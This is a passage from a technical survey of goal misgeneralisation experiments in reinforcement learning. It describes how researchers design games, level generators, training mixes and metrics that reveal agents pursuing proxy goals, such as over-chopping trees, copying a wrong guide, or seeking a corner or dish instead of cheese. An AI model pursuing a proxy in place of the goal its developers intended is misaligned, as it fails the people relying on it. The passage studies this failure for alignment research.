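Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, running each agent for at least 3 billion steps, then discarded the best and the worst before averaging. This gives cleaner curves but hides the extremes. If one of the ten agents trained on short episodes had learned the intended goal, the published averages would not show it.

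Tree Gridworld has no separate test at all. The agent lives on a 10 × 10 board with ten trees, learns continually, and never gets a fresh start. It earns +1 for each tree it chops down. When n trees are standing and n is below 10, a new tree appears at each step with probability

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

with r_min = 0.000001, r_max = 0.3 and n_max = 10. With nine trees standing, this gives a probability of 0.29. With five it is 0.22, and with one it is 0.087, or about one new tree every 12 steps. With none it drops to one in a million. Felling the last tree therefore slows regrowth by a factor of nearly 90,000, while felling any of the others makes only a modest difference. The agent should chop freely when trees are plentiful and leave them alone when they are scarce.

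At first the agent acted at random and rarely chopped anything, so the board was usually full. Chopping faster earned more reward, and nothing in its experience counted against chopping as fast as possible. As it improved, it stripped most of its 256 parallel boards bare and then earned almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to stop chopping when only one to three trees remained, and the trees came back. By the end it usually kept six to nine trees standing. When Shah and colleagues set r_min to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover.

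Shah and colleagues count the deforestation as goal misgeneralisation, with "chop as fast as possible" as the proxy and all the agent's past experience as the training data. The case is less clear than Monster Gridworld. Their definition requires that the agent could do the intended task with a little tuning, and this agent learned to chop sustainably only after a long time on nearly empty boards. One could also say the agent did not yet know how trees grow, which would be a lack of capability.

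The result also needs an independent check. Shah and colleagues released no code for the game. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) describes an open version with Procgen-style graphics and reports training an agent in it, but does not yet attempt to reproduce the deforestation.

### Copying another player

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) built the 3D game with coloured spheres for a different purpose. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, they wanted an agent that could learn from a more knowledgeable companion within a single episode and remember what it had learned afterwards.

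The agent has to visit the spheres in a hidden cyclic order, which also works in reverse. The first sphere it enters always earns +1. After that, the correct next sphere earns +1 and an incorrect one earns −1. With n spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is 2/(n − 1)!, or one in 12 for five spheres. In training, an expert bot often walks the correct route, so the agent loses much less reward by following it than by trying out orders. The bot also disappears and reappears during an episode, which encourages the agent to memorise the route.

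Bhoopchand and colleagues noticed the failure themselves. They had a bot demonstrate an incorrect route for the first half of an episode and then removed it. The agent followed the bot and kept walking the same route after the bot was gone. They found this unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. Shah and colleagues later used an "anti-expert", a bot that always moves to an incorrect next sphere, and the agent kept following it. The agent receives its latest reward as part of its observations, so it had evidence that the route was wrong.

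DeepMind (2022) presented this as an example that its researchers had not designed. Bhoopchand and colleagues did not design the failure, but they did design the agent's reliance on the bot by adding a term to the training objective that pushed the network to track the bot's position. Without this term, the agents in their comparison could not solve even part of the task.

The researchers also adjusted the difficulty of training to keep the bot useful. In a small, flat world with four spheres and fixed difficulty, the agent first learned to follow the bot, then to remember its route, and finally to work out the order by trial and error without the bot. This last behaviour is close to what one would want when the agent meets an anti-expert, but the agent no longer reached it when the worlds grew as it improved. For their best agent, the researchers used a score that is near 0 for an agent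 that does equally well alone, about 0.75 for one that only follows, and near 1 for one that also remembers. They made the tasks harder or easier to keep this score between 0.75 and 0.85. They did not plan for the agent to follow a bad guide, but this training method kept it reliant on the bot.

### Two objects on one square: Cheese on a Dish

In Cheese on a Dish, by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse in a 13 × 13 maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. In ordinary training levels, the cheese lies on a dish. In the test levels, the program places the cheese and the dish independently, so they are nearly always apart, and the mouse earns nothing for reaching the dish.

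Reaching either object ends the episode, so the mouse has to choose between them. In Cheese in the Corner, reaching the empty corner doesn't end the episode, so the mouse can go there first and then fetch the cheese. With a discount factor of 0.999, this detour reduces its reward very little, so the score falls sharply only if the mouse stays in the corner or runs out of time.

To get a clearer failure, Abdel Sadek and colleagues supplied six identical grids for the dish and only one for the cheese, since one grid for each would have made the objects equally prominent in the network's input. Agents trained by the usual method went for the dish when training levels never or very rarely separated the two objects. Separating them in about 1% of training levels was enough to correct this, a smaller share than in the corner maze.

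The game is based on a maze by Langosco and colleagues in which the ambiguity lay in the colour and shape of a single object, a yellow line. At test time, a red line and a yellow gem replaced it. Brown and Young later extended the idea to twelve objects that combine three colours with four shapes, and some of their training mazes include a distractor object that does not affect the reward.

### How the designs differ

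The table compares the games on features that affect what an experimenter can conclude from each game. It describes training without any levels added to penalise the proxy.

| Game | Cost of following the proxy in training | What favours the proxy | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | None | The direction is the same in every level | Screen image |
| Maze with fixed cheese | None | The place is the same in every level | Screen image, or the whole grid in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version |
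| Keys and Chests | Usually small | The agent needs a key before each chest | Screen image, or the whole grid in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version |
| Monster Gridworld | Small, because monsters are almost always present | Shields prevent penalties | Whole grid |
| Tree Gridworld | None until trees become scarce | Faster chopping pays at first | Whole grid |
| Cultural transmission | Little or none, because the experts are near-perfect | Copying is cheaper than guessing, and training rewards the network for tracking the bot | Partial view, with memory |
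| Cheese on a Dish | None | The dish appears six times in the input | Whole grid |

Hubinger had worried that such experiments would be too easy if the intended goal and the proxy earned identical rewards in training. CoinRun and the corner maze are open to this objection. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the training data cannot show whether the agent is rewarded for touching the coin or for reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues accept that misgeneralisation is unavoidable in these games unless the network's inductive bias happens to match the intended goal.

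Monster Gridworld is a better answer to Hubinger. As Shah and colleagues point out, the agent sometimes eats apples in training and gets a reward for it, but it never gets one for picking up a shield. A person reading the training episodes could work out that shields are useful only against monsters. Keys and Chests is similar, because the agent gets its reward at chests and never at keys. But training adjusts the network towards whatever scores well, and a policy that overvalues shields or keys scores well as long as monsters or chests are plentiful. Training can therefore include the information needed to tell the goals apart but give the agent little incentive to use it.

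Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or denser, meaning that the agent reaches it more often. "Move right" is a simple proxy, but it is no denser than the goal, since each level has one right-hand end and one coin. Keys are their example of a dense proxy. They cite earlier research by Singh and colleagues in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy for it. On this view, valuing keys could help an agent learn to open chests. The published game doesn't isolate this effect, because keys are scarcer than chests in training and the agent needs a key to open a chest, and either fact could also lead it to overvalue keys.

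Designers also have to decide how much the agent can see. A reader of Barnett's proposal predicted that Keys and Chests would work better if the agent had a memory and saw only the 5 × 5 area around it. The reader argued that an agent that saw the whole maze could easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which would also do well in the test. An agent with a limited view would have to explore, and would probably learn to grab every key it came across. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let their agents see the whole maze, and the agents still collected too many keys, so the failure does not require a limited view.

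Copying an expert became worthwhile in Bhoopchand and colleagues' sphere game because the order of the spheres was hidden. They prove that an agent cannot learn to copy an expert by reinforcement learning if it sees everything relevant to its reward and learns separately about every possible situation, because the expert's movements would then give it no new information.

The games also differ in how much the researchers had to adjust them to produce goal misgeneralisation. In the discussion of *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah told Maximilian Kaufmann, from memory, that the cultural transmission case had needed no such adjustment. For Monster Gridworld, he said, the team knew from the beginning which mechanism they wanted, but had to change the setup quite a bit before the results were reasonably clean. Using six copies of the dish is a similar adjustment.

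Coaxing does no harm if the purpose is to show that the failure can happen or to provide a reliable example for testing remedies. But it means nobody can use these games to estimate how often agents would misgeneralise in environments that no one had tuned. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about their own examples and suggest a more systematic study, in which researchers would list the features that stay fixed throughout training, vary them at test time, and measure what fraction lead to goal misgeneralisation.

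## Generating levels and setting the training mix

After picking an intended goal and a proxy, an experimenter needs a program that can generate thousands of different levels and a way to control how often those levels penalise the proxy. The program lays out walls, places the objects and may check that the level can be solved. Choices at each step affect which goal the agent follows after training.

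### Laying out the walls

Procgen's Maze game uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every room walled off from its neighbours. It goes through the walls between rooms in random order and removes a wall only if the rooms on either side are not yet connected. The table shows this process on a tiny maze, with rooms A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F below them.

| Wall between | Already connected? | Action | Connected groups afterwards |
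|---|---|---|---|
| B and E | No | Remove | BE |
| A and B | No | Remove | ABE |
| D and E | No | Remove | ABDE |
| A and D | Yes | Keep | ABDE |
| C and F | No | Remove | ABDE, CF |
| E and F | No | Remove | ABCDEF |
| B and C | Yes | Keep | ABCDEF |

The finished maze has lost five of its seven inner walls. Rooms A and D are next to each other, but the only way from one to the other is through B and E. Each removal joins two separate groups of rooms, so a maze with n rooms always loses exactly n − 1 walls, and there is exactly one route between any two rooms. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* and drew the size of each maze at random, from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25.

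Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a simpler method, giving each square of their 13 × 13 grid an independent 25% chance of being a wall. This often leaves loops and open areas, so a mouse heading for the corner can usually walk round a piece of cheese. But random walls can also cut the mouse off from the cheese.

### Placing objects and checking for a solution

In a Kruskal maze, the mouse can reach a single piece of cheese placed in any room. But keys and locks can make a level impossible. In Heist, a gem lies behind a network of coloured locks, and the level could not be solved if the red key were behind the red lock. Procgen therefore places keys and locks at random, subject to solvability constraints. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each Procgen game can be solved, though they do not guarantee it.

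Abdel Sadek and colleagues' program only requires that the objects are not inside walls and that the mouse does not start on the cheese. About 18% of their mazes were unsolvable when the cheese was in the corner, compared with about 7% when it was in a random place. Corners are easier to seal off because a corner square has only two neighbours, which are both walls in one maze out of 16. An interior square has four neighbours, which are all walls in one maze out of 256.

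Unsolvable levels give the agent no information about either goal, and they lower the highest possible test score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues judge what a good score is by the agents they trained only on distinguishing levels, where following the proxy can reduce the agent's reward.

An experimenter could instead solve every maze and throw away the impossible ones, but this takes time. *jaxgmg*, an open-source library of grid games for studying goal misgeneralisation, includes speed tests on a MacBook Air. On a 13 × 13 grid, the laptop generated about 960,000 random-wall mazes per second, but computed the shortest distances between all pairs of squares for only about 1,300. For a single piece of cheese, checking one route would be enough, and that takes much less computation.

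### Why the levels have to vary

Goal misgeneralisation requires an agent that is still competent in new levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured how many training levels this takes. The paper introduced CoinRun and also tested agents on Kruskal mazes, where they saw only the 9 × 9 area around them. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, first for training levels and then for new ones.

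| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new | Mazes, training | Mazes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 128,000 | not tested | not tested | 99.1 | 99.1 |

An agent trained on 1,000 mazes did well on those but failed almost a third of new ones. If an experimenter tested this agent by moving the cheese, many of its failures would be due to incompetence. It took far more training levels to close the gap between practised and new levels in the mazes than in CoinRun, perhaps partly because the agent had to explore the mazes and remember what it had seen.

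In a more extreme test from the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which finishing one level led to the next. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

Variety also helps an agent start learning. In each of eight of the games, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist, the same researchers trained agents on a single difficult level. After 200 million steps, the agents' average return was zero because random moves almost never reached the reward. A varied set contains some easy levels, where an untrained agent can reach the reward by chance and begin to improve.

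Varying the walls and obstacles does not teach an agent which goal to pursue. The CoinRun agent with an unlimited supply of levels trained on about two million of them and then solved 98% of new ones. The coin was at the far right of every level, in both training and testing, so an agent that had only learned to run right could have scored just as well. To affect whether an agent learns to pursue the coin or to run right, the experimenter has to vary the coin's position.

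### Mixing two generators

Abdel Sadek and colleagues control this kind of variety with two level generators per game. One makes non-distinguishing levels and the other makes distinguishing ones. The training distribution is a mixture of the two:

Λ_train = (1 − α) · Λ_non-distinguishing + α · Λ_distinguishing

Whenever the program needs a new level, it uses the second generator with probability α and the first otherwise. The researchers tried values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1, plus 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested every agent only on levels from the second generator.

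For the corner game, the first generator puts the cheese in the top left square, adds walls to the other squares, and then places the mouse. The second generator adds the walls first and then puts the cheese and the mouse on random free squares. It occasionally makes a level that isn't distinguishing, because the cheese is unreachable or lands in the corner, which has a chance of 1 in 169. With α, the nominal share of training levels from the second generator, set to 1%, about 0.92% of all training mazes would penalise a mouse for going to the corner. The difference is too small to matter much here, but α could be quite misleading in a game with many impossible levels.

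The generators must also keep training and test levels separate. Procgen creates each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. In their version of CoinRun, Shah and colleagues used the earlier seeds for training and later ones for testing.

### The usual training run

Most of these experiments train the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains two functions together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return the agent can expect from its current situation. PPO runs many copies of the game in parallel, and then compares how well each action turned out with what the critic had predicted. The difference is the action's advantage, A. PPO makes an action more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative, but it limits the size of each change. If r is the action's new probability divided by its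 old one, PPO tries to increase

min(r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) moves any value of r outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 to the nearest end of it. Suppose a mouse turned left at a junction with probability 0.5, and this went better than expected. PPO gains nothing from raising the probability above 0.6 until it has collected new experience. The training objective also includes a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour, called an entropy bonus, so that the agent keeps trying different moves.

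Langosco and colleagues ran 256 copies of the game at once, collected 256 steps from each copy, and trained the agent on each batch three times. A full run took 200 million steps, or about 3,000 batches, on a fixed set of 100,000 levels. Their network uses the design of IMPALA, an earlier DeepMind system, without the memory. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it can detect similar shapes in different places. Cobbe and colleagues had found that a smaller, older convolutional network almost completely failed to learn Procgen's varied levels.

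Each of Langosco and colleagues' runs took about 30 hours on a V100, a graphics processor (GPU). For Procgen's easy setting, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 25 million steps, which they estimate take about three GPU hours. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained for 200 million steps in the corner game in about 40 minutes. They used a faster GPU, the A100, but they also replaced pictures with small grids of zeros and ones and wrote the games in JAX, a programming library that can run many of them in parallel on the GPU. In speed tests on a laptop, using colour images instead of the simple grids slowed the corner game in *jaxgmg* from 3.2 million steps per second to about 50,000.

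That library has versions of all three games from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, along with simplified environments similar to the monster, lava and cultural transmission ones. It offers Kruskal mazes, random walls and three other kinds of layout. Its documentation describes it as unfinished research code, and the built-in PPO training covers only some of the games, including Cheese in the Corner. Langosco and colleagues have released their modified Procgen games and training code, which suit experiments that use images.

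### Why training may tolerate the proxy

PPO trains a policy to maximise its average performance over the training levels. If few of those levels penalise the proxy, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere still has a high average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this formally.

Theorem 1 assumes that both goals are scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training finds some policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. The shares of C-distinguishing levels in training and deployment are again α and β. The theorem states that if α ≤ ε, then at least one policy within the training tolerance is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best possible return there.

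The proof builds such a policy level by level. In each distinguishing level, the policy takes a route that is best for the proxy but loses more than C under the intended goal. The definition of a distinguishing level guarantees that such a route exists. In every other level, the policy takes any route that is best for the proxy. If the level is non-distinguishing, that route is also best for the intended goal.

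Suppose α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, C = 0.8 and β = 1.

- **In training**, the policy loses nothing in 99% of levels and at most 1 in the remaining 1%. Its average loss is at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, which is within the tolerance of 0.02.
- **In deployment**, every level is distinguishing, and the policy loses more than 0.8 in each. Its average loss is therefore more than 0.8.

A developer who looked only at the average training return would see a policy at most one percentage point below perfect.

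With more distinguishing levels, this policy stops being acceptable. It loses more than 0.8 × α in training, so it is certain to fall outside the tolerance once α reaches 0.025. Between 0.02 and 0.025, whether it does depends on how much it loses in each distinguishing level. A policy that follows the proxy in only some of those levels could stay within the tolerance at a higher α.

The theorem shows that a bad policy can pass, but it does not predict how often training will produce one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out inductive bias, which might favour the intended goal or the proxy. The tolerance, ε, stands for how far a real training run falls short of an optimal policy. Nobody sets its value, which depends on the game, the network and the length of training. If training always found an exactly optimal policy, ε would be zero, and any positive share of distinguishing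 levels would rule out the policy in the proof. Researchers have to train agents on different mixes to find out what share is enough in practice.

### How much variety was enough

Three groups have varied how often, or how far, the rewarding object moves away from its usual place. The results below all use ordinary training, where the mix of levels stays fixed and no method selects the more informative ones.

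| Study | Game | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | CoinRun | Share of levels with a randomly placed coin | 2% greatly reduced the failure, and more helped further |
| Langosco and colleagues | Maze | Size of the region around the corner that could contain the cheese, from 1 to 16 | Slow improvement; the mouse relied on location until the region was quite large |
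| Shah and colleagues | CoinRun | How far from the end of the level the coin could be | Coins in the last 20% of the level were enough |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Cheese in the Corner | α | About 10% needed |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Keys and Chests | α | About 10% needed |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Cheese on a Dish | α | About 1% needed |

In the CoinRun experiments, Langosco and colleagues' 2% is a share of levels, whereas Shah and colleagues' 20% is the stretch at the end of the level where the coin could appear. Shah and colleagues' program placed the coin at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length with equal probability, so it was short of the end in about two-thirds of the training levels. Their experiment shows that the coin didn't have to move far in training for the agent to look for it anywhere in the test, but since the coin moved in most levels, it doesn't show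 that changing only a few would be enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the 2% result as preventing goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues themselves say only that the agent's behaviour was "greatly improved". They didn't try any share between zero and 2%, so an even smaller share might have worked.

Their maze experiment, like Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, changed how far the goal was moved as well as the share of levels in which it was moved. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of a 3 × 3 region at the corner. It is then away from the corner square in eight mazes out of nine, far more than 2%. But it is never more than a few steps away, so a mouse can do well by going to that part of the maze and picking up the cheese there. Training on these levels penalises "stay exactly in the corner" but not "go to the corner area". A training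 mix can therefore contain many levels that distinguish the intended goal from one proxy, but almost none that distinguish it from a slightly different proxy.

A small region was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze, possibly because the two agents see their levels differently. In the original CoinRun, the picture is centred on the agent, so a coin just ahead looks much the same whether the agent is near the end of the level or halfway along. An agent that has learned to jump for coins in the last fifth of the level can use the same skill earlier. In the maze, the agent sees the whole layout from above, so cheese on the far side appears in a part of the picture where the agent has never seen it. The two groups also used different algorithms and networks, so their results do not isolate the effect of the view.

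### Why no single percentage carries over

The required share can change even within a single game. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of identical grids that show the network where the dish is. Their main experiments used six. With one, ordinary training was fairly reliable even when very few levels separated the two objects. Adding grids made the failure much more likely, although the mazes, rewards and training mix stayed the same. Theorem 1 does not cover how the network receives its input, so it cannot explain this difference.

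The 1% threshold also depends on the length of training. With a share of 0.1% in the same game, agents still went for the dish after 200 million steps, but gradually stopped with further training. This fits the theorem if longer training reduces the tolerance ε. Below 0.1%, extra training helped less, and even after 1.5 billion steps ordinary training was not as reliable as most of the methods that seek out informative levels were after 200 million.

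Another experiment varied where the cheese could go in the distinguishing levels of the corner game. The researchers confined it to a c × c square in the top left, with c up to 13, the width of the grid. Ordinary training did badly at every size, even at 13, where the cheese can be anywhere, as in the main experiments. The share of distinguishing levels must therefore have been below the roughly 10% that ordinary training needs, and spreading the cheese more widely did not make up for that.

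Some of the difference between games may come from how much reward an agent loses by following the proxy in each distinguishing level. A mouse that goes to the dish loses the whole reward. In Keys and Chests, the 60-step detour for spare keys described earlier reduces the reward by only about 6%. If 10% of training levels carry that penalty, the average loss is around 0.6%. A dish-seeking mouse loses more, about 1%, even when only 1% of levels separate the dish from the cheese. This could help explain why the key game needs a larger share of distinguishing levels.

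That explanation does not cover the corner game, because a mouse that stays in the empty corner also loses all the reward. It may get fewer chances to learn, since it can spend the rest of its 128 steps there, whereas a mouse that wrongly goes to the dish ends the episode and soon gets another try. PPO also cannot reinforce a move towards the cheese that the mouse never makes. By contrast, an agent running right in CoinRun sometimes hits a randomly placed coin by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test whether this explains the difference.

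The absolute number of distinguishing levels does not seem to be what matters. In CoinRun, 2% of 100,000 levels is only 2,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran 256 copies of the game at once and generated a new batch of levels for every 32,768 training steps. At one new level per copy in each batch, a full run would use about 1.6 million levels. A 1% share would include about 16,000 distinguishing levels, but agents in the corner game still misgeneralised.

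The two studies also used different training settings. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, which controls how far each update moves the network, while Langosco and colleagues used 0.0005. The entropy bonus in the corner and dish games was also a tenth of the one in CoinRun. A lower value for either setting could plausibly make an agent slower to unlearn a proxy, so the gap between 2% in CoinRun and 10% in the corner maze cannot be attributed to the games alone.

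An experimenter with a new game therefore has to measure its threshold. Training eight agents at each of seven values of α takes 56 runs. That is 1,680 GPU hours at 30 GPU hours per run, as in Langosco and colleagues' games, or about 37 GPU hours at 40 minutes per run. Including α = 0 among the seven values shows what the network learns when nothing penalises the proxy, and including α = 1 shows whether it can learn the intended goal at all.

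## Measuring goals separately from competence

Suppose a mouse gets the cheese in 95% of its training mazes but only 20% of test mazes, where the cheese has been moved. The mouse could be walking to the corner where the cheese used to be, or it could be bumping into walls. Even when it gets the cheese in a test maze, it may have run into it on its way elsewhere. Comparing agent and device mixtures would separate these cases in principle, but the calculation is impractical for large games, so experimenters rely on simpler counts.

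### Scoring the same behaviour under both goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their agents on the intended reward alone, but also scored them with a proxy reward for reaching the corner or the dish. They measured the intended return on 256 non-distinguishing levels to check that the agents could play at all.

In the corner and dish games, agents earned a high return on non-distinguishing levels with every training mix. On distinguishing levels, the proxy return was high where the intended return was low. The low-scoring agents could still navigate unfamiliar mazes, but they went to the wrong place.

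Both checks are necessary. A good score on non-distinguishing levels shows that the agent learned the game, but its skills might still fail when the cheese moves. A high proxy return rules that out, because a mouse that can't navigate the test mazes will seldom reach the corner. A poor score on non-distinguishing levels doesn't always mean the agent is incompetent. In Keys and Chests, agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did worse when keys were scarce, because that situation was unfamiliar to them.

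The proxy return also has a ceiling, which can be low. In the corner game, the corner is a wall in 25% of test mazes. When the corner is open, other walls cut the mouse off from it about 18% of the time. Even a perfect corner-seeker could therefore reach the corner in only about 62% of test mazes (0.75 × 0.82), and slightly fewer because hitting the cheese on the way ends the episode. A proxy return of 0.6 would be close to the maximum.

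In Keys and Chests, the average number of keys in the mouse's inventory replaces the proxy return. This measure is harder to interpret, because a mouse may carry many keys either because it is pursuing keys or because it fails to find chests. The number of chests it opens helps distinguish the two cases.

### Measuring competence whatever the goal

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures competence by mean episode length, which doesn't depend on which object the agent prefers. In a simplified maze, a trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach a goal object, and an agent moving at random took 96. Counting successes would have shown little about competence, because even the random agent usually reached an object before the 500-step limit. On a scale from random (0%) to trained (100%), an agent that averaged 27 steps would score (96 − 27) /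 (96 − 4), or 75%.

Mean episode length can be misleading when an agent sometimes gets stuck. Suppose an agent reaches an object in 4 steps in 80% of levels and pushes against a wall until the 500-step limit in the other 20%. Its mean episode length is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 500, or about 103 steps. This is worse than a random agent, which rarely gets stuck for long because it eventually moves away from the wall. Evaluations should therefore report the share of episodes that time out next to the mean.

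In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralisation when it reached the end but missed the coin. But they measured capability failures on levels like those used in training, where the coin is usually at the end, and goal misgeneralisation on test levels with randomly placed coins. If moving the coin causes the agent to die or get stuck, neither figure includes that failure.

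Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show a *CoinRun* test level with monsters near the coin, where the trained agent stays on the left and never approaches them. In another level, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely. The agent is stuck in both levels, but in the second it has already reached the place that the proxy goal favours. Experimenters who count stuck agents should therefore also record where each one got stuck.

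Brown and Young record one of three outcomes for every episode: the agent reaches object A first, reaches object B first, or reaches neither within 200 steps. If the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, the agent reached A first in 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%, of the episodes in which it reached either object. The remaining 20% is counted separately, so that poor navigation isn't mistaken for a lack of preference between the objects. But "neither" does not always mean incompetence, because an agent may be able to reach two unfamiliar objects and not go to them. Testing it on its old training goal in the same mazes would show whether it can still navigate.

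### Reaching the goal by accident

An agent that only runs right in CoinRun will often hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by calculating how frequently an agent would collect a coin it could not see. An experimenter can measure this rate by removing the coin from the agent's view while leaving it in the game. The agent keeps all its skill at jumping and dodging, so any difference between how often it touches a visible coin and a hidden one must come from seeing it.

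Armstrong and colleagues used a different baseline, a simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and the baseline got it in 55.50%.

The comparison shows that a score of 59% is weak evidence of coin-seeking, since a program that knows nothing about coins does nearly as well. The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be an accident of which levels came up. If both agents played 50,000 levels, that kind of chance would typically shift the gap by only about 0.3 points. (Differences between training runs are another matter.)

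What the gap cannot show is how much the coin attracted the agent. The trained agent differs from the baseline in skill as well as in whatever it learned about coins. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the whole gap comes from avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck, because an agent that survives longer passes more coins. The effect of the coin could also be larger than the gap, or negative:

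- If an equally skilled agent that couldn't see coins would score 52%, perhaps because it jumps more and sails over them, then seeing the coin added about 7 points.
- If that agent would score 62%, then seeing the coin cost about 3 points, as it might if the trained agent sometimes mistook coins for obstacles.

Armstrong and colleagues watched the agent play to see whether it was pursuing the coin. It moved right past the coin, and in one level it kept jumping at the end wall with the coin in view behind it. Levels last up to 1,000 steps, so it had time to go back. This is good evidence that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin in that level, but a few recordings can't rule out that the coin had a small effect across 50,000 levels. An invisible-coin test on the same agent would measure that effect directly.

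The two groups' results are not directly comparable. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from Langosco and colleagues', and that a member of Langosco's group confirmed that the baselines differed. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed fewer coins than their invisible-coin baseline, but such comparisons also depend on how the experimenter counts deaths. If early deaths count as missed coins only in the baseline, the agent will seem to pursue coins more than it does.

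### Turning a score into a fraction

A raw score is easier to interpret as a fraction of the distance between accidental success and the best possible result:

F = (S − B) / (M − B)

Here S is the agent's score, B is the score of an agent that ignores the intended goal, and M is the best possible score. F is 0 for an agent that succeeds only by accident, 1 for one that does as well as the levels allow, and negative for one that scores below B.

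If every coin is within reach, M is 100%, and the standard CoinRun agent has an F of (59.13 − 55.50) / (100 − 55.50), or 0.08. ACE, a method Armstrong and colleagues developed to correct the failure, scored 71.70%, which gives an F of 0.36.

They describe ACE's gain over the baseline as more than four times the standard agent's, since 16.20 / 3.63 is about 4.5. This ratio depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline, the score of a skilled agent that couldn't see coins, were 58%, the ratio would rise to about 12, although neither trained agent would have changed. The fractions would change much less, from 0.08 to 0.03 for the standard agent and from 0.36 to 0.33 for ACE.

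M is often below 100%. An experimenter who doesn't know its value can use the score of agents trained only on distinguishing levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do. This score also accounts for the mistakes that even a well-trained network makes.

### Unsolvable levels, time limits and discounting

Unsolvable levels can conceal a failure. Suppose a mouse in the corner game succeeds in 82% of non-distinguishing mazes and 82% of distinguishing ones. About 18% of the first kind and 7% of the second are unsolvable, so the mouse solved every solvable non-distinguishing maze but only 82/93, or 88%, of the solvable distinguishing ones. Brown and Young avoid this problem by discarding any maze with an unreachable open square.

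The time limit, or horizon, can distort results in both directions. If it is too short, the agent may never reach a situation where the two goals diverge. If Shah and colleagues had stopped the Monster Gridworld test after 25 steps, monsters would still have been present in almost every episode, and collecting shields would have looked sensible.

A longer step limit gives an incompetent agent more time to succeed by luck. The random agent needs 96 steps on average to reach an object. If we assume for simplicity that its chance is the same at every step, it would succeed in about 23% of episodes with a limit of 25 steps, 74% with a limit of 128, and over 99% with a limit of 500. The trained agent needs about 4 steps, so the 25-step limit would separate the two well. In a larger maze, the same limit might cut off competent agents too.

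The discount factor determines how much a detour lowers the return. Suppose the cheese is 10 steps away, but the mouse visits the corner first and reaches the cheese after 40. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, the detour cuts the return by 3%, from 0.99 to 0.96. With 0.95, which Brown and Young use in training, the return from the same reward would fall by 79%, from 0.63 to 0.14. The mouse behaves the same way in both cases, but only the first score looks like success. Recording which target the mouse reached first, and after how many steps, avoids this problem.

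### Maps by cheese position

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made maps that show where an agent fails, which an average over many mazes doesn't show. They used 122 versions of a single maze that differed only in where the cheese was. The colour of each square gives the mouse's average return per episode over 512 steps with the cheese there.

Different failures should leave different patterns on such a map. A mouse that always heads for the corner will do well when the cheese lies along its usual route and badly when it lies elsewhere. A mouse that gets lost will do well only when the cheese is near its starting point. A mouse that reliably seeks the cheese will have a high return on nearly every square it can reach.

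As the share of distinguishing levels in training rose, the mouse generally reached the cheese in more locations. The maps also showed "blind spots", the researchers' term for cheese positions where some trained agents failed. A single blind spot among 122 squares would barely change an average over random mazes.

Each map covers only one maze and one trained agent, the first of eight training runs. The results for failed squares also come from few attempts. An episode lasts up to 128 steps, so a mouse that never finds the cheese gets four tries in 512 steps, while one that finds it in 10 steps gets about fifty. Before calling a square a blind spot, the experimenter should check that walls don't seal it off.

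### Arrow maps and the decision square

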